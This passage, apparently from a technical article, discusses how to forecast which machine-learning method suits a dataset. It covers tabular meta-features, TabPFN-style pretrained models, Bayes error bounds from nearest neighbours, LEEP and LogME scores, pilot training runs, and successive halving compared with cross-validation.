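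In 2023 Duncan McElfresh and colleagues ran 19 methods on 176 tabular datasets and found that the performance gap between trees and neural networks was related to a dataset's size and the irregularity of its columns. On many of the datasets, though, the gap was negligible, or light tuning of the boosted trees mattered more than the choice between trees and networks.

Jiang and colleagues examined 3,030 tables, one property at a time. On average, 57% of columns held categories, such as contract type, in tables where networks won, compared with 44% where trees won and 37% where TabPFN won. Columns were more lopsided where trees won, with an average skewness of 0.80, compared with 0.65 where networks won. A tree uses only whether a value is above or below a cutoff, so a few extreme values hardly affect it.

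With thousands of tables, even a small difference between averages is statistically significant, but the groups can still overlap so much that the property is of little use for any one table. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether such properties predict the winner on an unseen table. For each of the 51 tables in TabArena, the benchmark by Erickson and colleagues, they trained a meta-learner on the other 50 and had it name the winner. They compared it with a simple baseline that always named whichever side had won more often on those 50.

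| Choice | Usual winner | Five basic measurements | 277 further measurements | All 282 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks or trees | 54.9% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary or pretrained methods | 78.4% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| TabICLv2 or TabPFN-2.6 (both pretrained) | 51.0% | 45.1% | 45.1% | 45.1% |

Each percentage is the share of tables forecast correctly. The basic measurements were the numbers of rows and columns, their ratio, and the shares of categorical columns and missing values. Only one entry beats the simple baseline, with 41 tables right instead of 40.

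Herre and colleagues also tested whether any single measurement correlates with the gap between methods. With 277 measurements, about 14 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. After a correction for this, none passed for networks against trees. One passed for each of the other two choices, but only the one for TabICLv2 against TabPFN-2.6 improved forecasts on unseen tables. That measurement, which is how well a table's columns typically predict one another, raised the share of correct forecasts from 51.0% to 76.5% when used alone.

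That figure is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the measurement using all 51 tables, including the one they then held out. But an experiment supports the result. They added columns of independent noise to an artificial problem with three useful columns, and this hurt TabICLv2 much more than TabPFN-2.6. Most of the difference disappeared when they made the noise columns near-copies of one another.

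With only 51 tables, the result for networks against trees has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so a modest signal could have gone unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues found that with fewer than 50 randomly chosen tables, the ranking of methods varies widely, and a method that is mediocre overall sometimes comes first. However, Herre and colleagues tuned the methods more thoroughly than Jiang and colleagues, who used default settings. Herre and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis, which found that earlier conclusions about trees and networks depended heavily on how the studies had tested the methods and disappeared under better procedures.

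Measurements may work better for other choices. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods whose workings a person can follow, such as small decision trees, on 216 tables. The properties of a table reliably showed which of two methods would do better when the task was to predict a number, but not when it was to predict a yes/no label. The same two methods, one that adds up a curve for each column and one that searches for a formula, also dominated overall at predicting numbers. A stable ranking makes winners easier to predict, but it also makes a selector less useful, since a fixed choice will usually be right.

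### Pretrained tabular models in 2026

Models such as TabPFN have changed the choice of method. They take the whole training table and the new rows as input, then predict labels for the new rows without adjusting any weights. What they learned from earlier tables acts as their inductive bias.

On TabArena's public ranking in 2026, the four best single models were all pretrained, according to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (mindfulmodeler, 2026) notes that at an earlier point only a computationally heavy combination of many methods beat the best pretrained model, and that some of the people behind TabArena come from the laboratory that makes the pretrained model TabPFN. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026), an outside test, also found a pretrained model ahead. It ran 13 methods on 19 tables of up to 48,800 rows and rated the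 methods like chess players, so a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The best pretrained model, LimiX-2, scored 1,503, and the best boosted trees scored 673. XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, scored below plain logistic regression, which suggests that the trees ran without much tuning.

The most useful evidence on when pretrained models fail comes from *Beyond IID* (2026), whose authors include developers of TabPFN and TabICL. The paper compares 11 methods on 142 tables picked by hand from 1,128. At least one pretrained model was clearly best on half of the tables and level with the best ordinary method on another 20%. The pretrained models clearly lost on the remaining 42.

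At first sight, they lost on several kinds of table, including those with many columns, those with categories that have many values, and those where the rule has to predict the future. Most of this was due to the size of the tables. For example, 57% of the tables that require predicting the future had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the researchers considered all the properties together, the only two that still mattered were having more than 100,000 rows and having to predict for new groups, such as patients from a hospital that isn't in the training data.

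Anyone can check both properties before training. But this too is an association across the tables the researchers studied, and Herre and colleagues have shown that such associations can fail on new tables. The aftershock data are another reason for caution. They had more than 131,000 training examples and the test was on unseen earthquakes, so someone going by these two properties would probably have chosen tuned trees or ordinary networks over a formula with two adjustable numbers.

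The grouping isn't always visible in the table either. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same record of bank transactions. One wants to find past frauds for an investigation, so a random split into training and test rows matches the task. The other wants to stop frauds as they happen and has to test on later transactions. The phone company is in the second position because it wants to know who will leave next year. On two tables with groups, the ranking of methods changed a great deal when a random split replaced a grouped one. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.49 on one table and 0.60 on the other, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

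### The lowest achievable error

The company could ask how well any method could do instead of which method will win. Mignan and Broccardo noticed that every aftershock model levelled off at an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86, whatever its size, which suggests that the inputs set the limit. The Bayes error is the risk of the best possible rule, and it is zero only if the inputs determine the label.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 how to bound it with the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. With enough data, the nearest neighbour is almost identical to the new case. If a case like this has label 1 with probability p, the two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), while the best rule is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. With p = 0.9, that is 18% for the nearest neighbour and 10% for the best rule. For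 two labels and a nearest-neighbour error of R, the general result is

(1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ R.

If the nearest-neighbour method is wrong on 20% of cases, the lowest achievable error is between 11.3% and 20%. No method could reach 5% with the present data, so a manager who demands that would need better columns or cleaner labels.

Snoopy, a system by Cedric Renggli and colleagues, turns this into a feasibility study for images and text. It passes the data through many pretrained networks and computes the bound from each network's internal features. It keeps the lowest estimate because converting the data into features can lose information about the label but can't add any. Renggli and colleagues tested the system on six datasets with various amounts of label noise and found that using it to decide how many labels to clean could save labelling time and money.

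The formula holds only in the limit of unlimited data. With a finite sample, the nearest neighbour may be far from the new case, which usually raises the estimate and can make a feasible project look hopeless. In an extreme case, the label is the parity of all the inputs. The true Bayes error is then zero, but a neighbour that differs in a single column always has the wrong label.

No other estimator can avoid this without assumptions. Suppose that no row appears twice in the sample and the labels look like coin tosses. Each label may really be random, in which case the Bayes error is 50%, or each possible row may have a fixed label that was set by a single coin toss, in which case it is 0%. The samples look the same in both cases. An estimate of the lowest error is therefore a forecast that relies on similar rows having similar label probabilities. It also doesn't show which method will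 come close to that error.

### Choosing a pretrained network

For image and language tasks, people usually start with a network already trained on other data and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the new data. Hundreds of such networks are available, and fine-tuning each one takes a lot of computation, so researchers have devised scores that rank them without fine-tuning.

Cuong Nguyen and colleagues introduced one of these scores, LEEP, in 2020. It uses the network's outputs for its old classes:

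1. Run the network on the new labelled examples and record the probability it gives to each old class.
2. Work out how often each new label goes with each old class.
3. Use these frequencies to turn the network's outputs into probabilities for the new labels.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

Suppose that a network sorts photographs into animals and vehicles, and the new task is to tell horses from lorries, with equal numbers of each. If the network gives "animal" a probability of 0.9 for every horse and 0.1 for every lorry, then 90% of the weight on "animal" belongs to horses. The probability of the correct label for each photograph is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the score is −0.20. A network that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for every photograph scores −0.69.

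LogME, which Kaichao You and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the network's internal features. It assumes that each new label is a weighted sum of these features plus noise, and computes the probability of the observed labels, averaged over all possible weights. Useless features don't raise the score, because they add many badly fitting weightings to the average.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that, for a network moving from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, LEEP's correlation with final accuracy was up to 30% higher than the best earlier score's. Kaichao You and colleagues reported that computing LogME was up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning every candidate. Both scores can be computed before any training on the new data, but they need its labels. Because they measure the network before fine-tuning, they can underrate one whose features would adapt well. They rank the candidates but don't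 predict their error rates.

### Pilot runs

A pilot run trains the method itself for a short time. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, measured how well the start of a run predicts its final accuracy. They trained three types of network on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with randomly chosen settings such as step size. This gave 23,788 runs of 15 epochs (passes through the training data). For each of the six combinations of network and collection, they trained boosted trees on about 80% of the runs to predict final accuracy from four settings and the first five epochs.

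On the other runs, the predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy. For one network on CIFAR-10, they were off by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 26.9 for always guessing the mean. Predictions made after one epoch were nearly as accurate. Adding measurements of the gradients and weights to the loss and accuracy curves improved the predictions in every case, though sometimes too little to matter.

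These forecasts suit a company that trains the same network on the same data thousands of times, but they are less useful for a new dataset. When Naik and colleagues applied a predictor trained on CIFAR-10 to runs of the same network on Fashion-MNIST, its average error was 31.3 points, compared with 3.8 for a predictor trained on Fashion-MNIST itself. Accuracies are generally higher on Fashion-MNIST, which the CIFAR-10 training data didn't reflect. The predictor still separated better runs from worse ones, with an AUC of 0.92 for whether a run would end in the upper half. The study compares settings within one type of network, so it doesn't show whether a pilot can be used to choose between a network and boosted trees.

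Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, compared such predictors with a simple forecast that the final error will equal the current validation error. They trained 1,560 small networks on 13 families of mathematical functions for up to 240 epochs, and tested each predictor on a family left out of its training data. After 12 epochs, the best predictor that used the run's history had a 30% smaller error than the simple forecast. After 48 epochs, there was no clear difference. After a fifth of the full training, the current validation error may therefore be enough to forecast the final error.

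Pilot runs can also show which examples are worth training on. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 2,048 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Among problems that the model solved equally often at the start, its success rate rose steadily on some and stayed flat or fell on others. When trained only on the 41% of problems where the full run had shown it could learn, the model reached the same accuracy in 3.6 times fewer steps.

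Finding those problems by a full run would cancel the saving, so Zhou and colleagues train a copy of the model briefly on a small sample. They then measure its success on every problem before and after:

score = (1 − success before) × (improvement, or 0 if there is none)

If two problems both start at a 10% success rate and only one improves, rising to 70%, it scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the other scores 0. The success rate before training can't replace the short run, because it is the same for both problems. Success rates after the short run rank the problems in nearly the same order as those after the full run, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Zhou and colleagues define this learnability score for a particular model, training method and budget, so it isn't a property of the problem alone.

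### Compared with trying several methods

The alternative to all these checks is to train several methods on part of the data, test them on the rest, and keep the one that performs best.

| Check | Stage | Work on the new dataset | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the table | Before training | Statistics of the columns | The likely winner, from other tables |
| Estimate of the lowest error | Before training | One pass through existing networks and a search for neighbours | Whether a target is within reach |
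| LEEP or LogME | Before training | One pass through each candidate network | A ranking of pretrained networks |
| Pilot runs | After trial runs | The first part of each training run | A ranking on this dataset |
| Trying all candidates | After trial runs | Full training, several times over | A choice close to the best candidate |

For tabular data, trying several methods is usually better than predicting the winner. *Beyond IID* tried eight ordinary methods with 25 random settings each and trained every setting on eight different parts of the data, which makes 1,600 training runs per split. A selector that picked the right method in advance would save seven-eighths of them. But for networks against trees, the selectors of Herre and colleagues did no better than a coin toss, so a company relying on one would often use the remaining runs on the wrong family. Pretrained models make the full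 comparison take less compute, because they need no tuning, although their predictions are slow. A logistic regression adds almost no compute, and in the aftershock case it would have settled the choice of method.

With 11 candidates and 10,000 rows, cross-validation guarantees that the candidate it chooses has an average risk at most 1.5 percentage points above that of the best candidate trained on half the data, provided that future cases come from the same source. There is no such guarantee when the choice is based on a forecast from other people's tables.

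When each training run takes days, as with large networks, the balance shifts. LEEP and LogME can cut hundreds of pretrained networks to a handful, and the company can then fine-tune those. For the remaining candidates, a standard way of using pilots is successive halving. Suppose there are 16 settings and a full run takes 16 epochs:

1. Train all 16 for one epoch and keep the best eight.
2. Continue these to epoch 2 and keep four.
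3. Continue these to epoch 4 and keep two.
4. Continue these to epoch 8 and train the better one to the end.

This takes 48 epochs instead of 256, but it can reduce accuracy by dropping a setting that starts slowly and would have finished first.

When many methods are tried on a small table, one may win by luck. For tables with fewer than 500 training rows, *Beyond IID* split the data into five parts and repeated the procedure five times with different splits, for 25 training runs per setting instead of eight. The settings chosen this way consistently did better on the test data.
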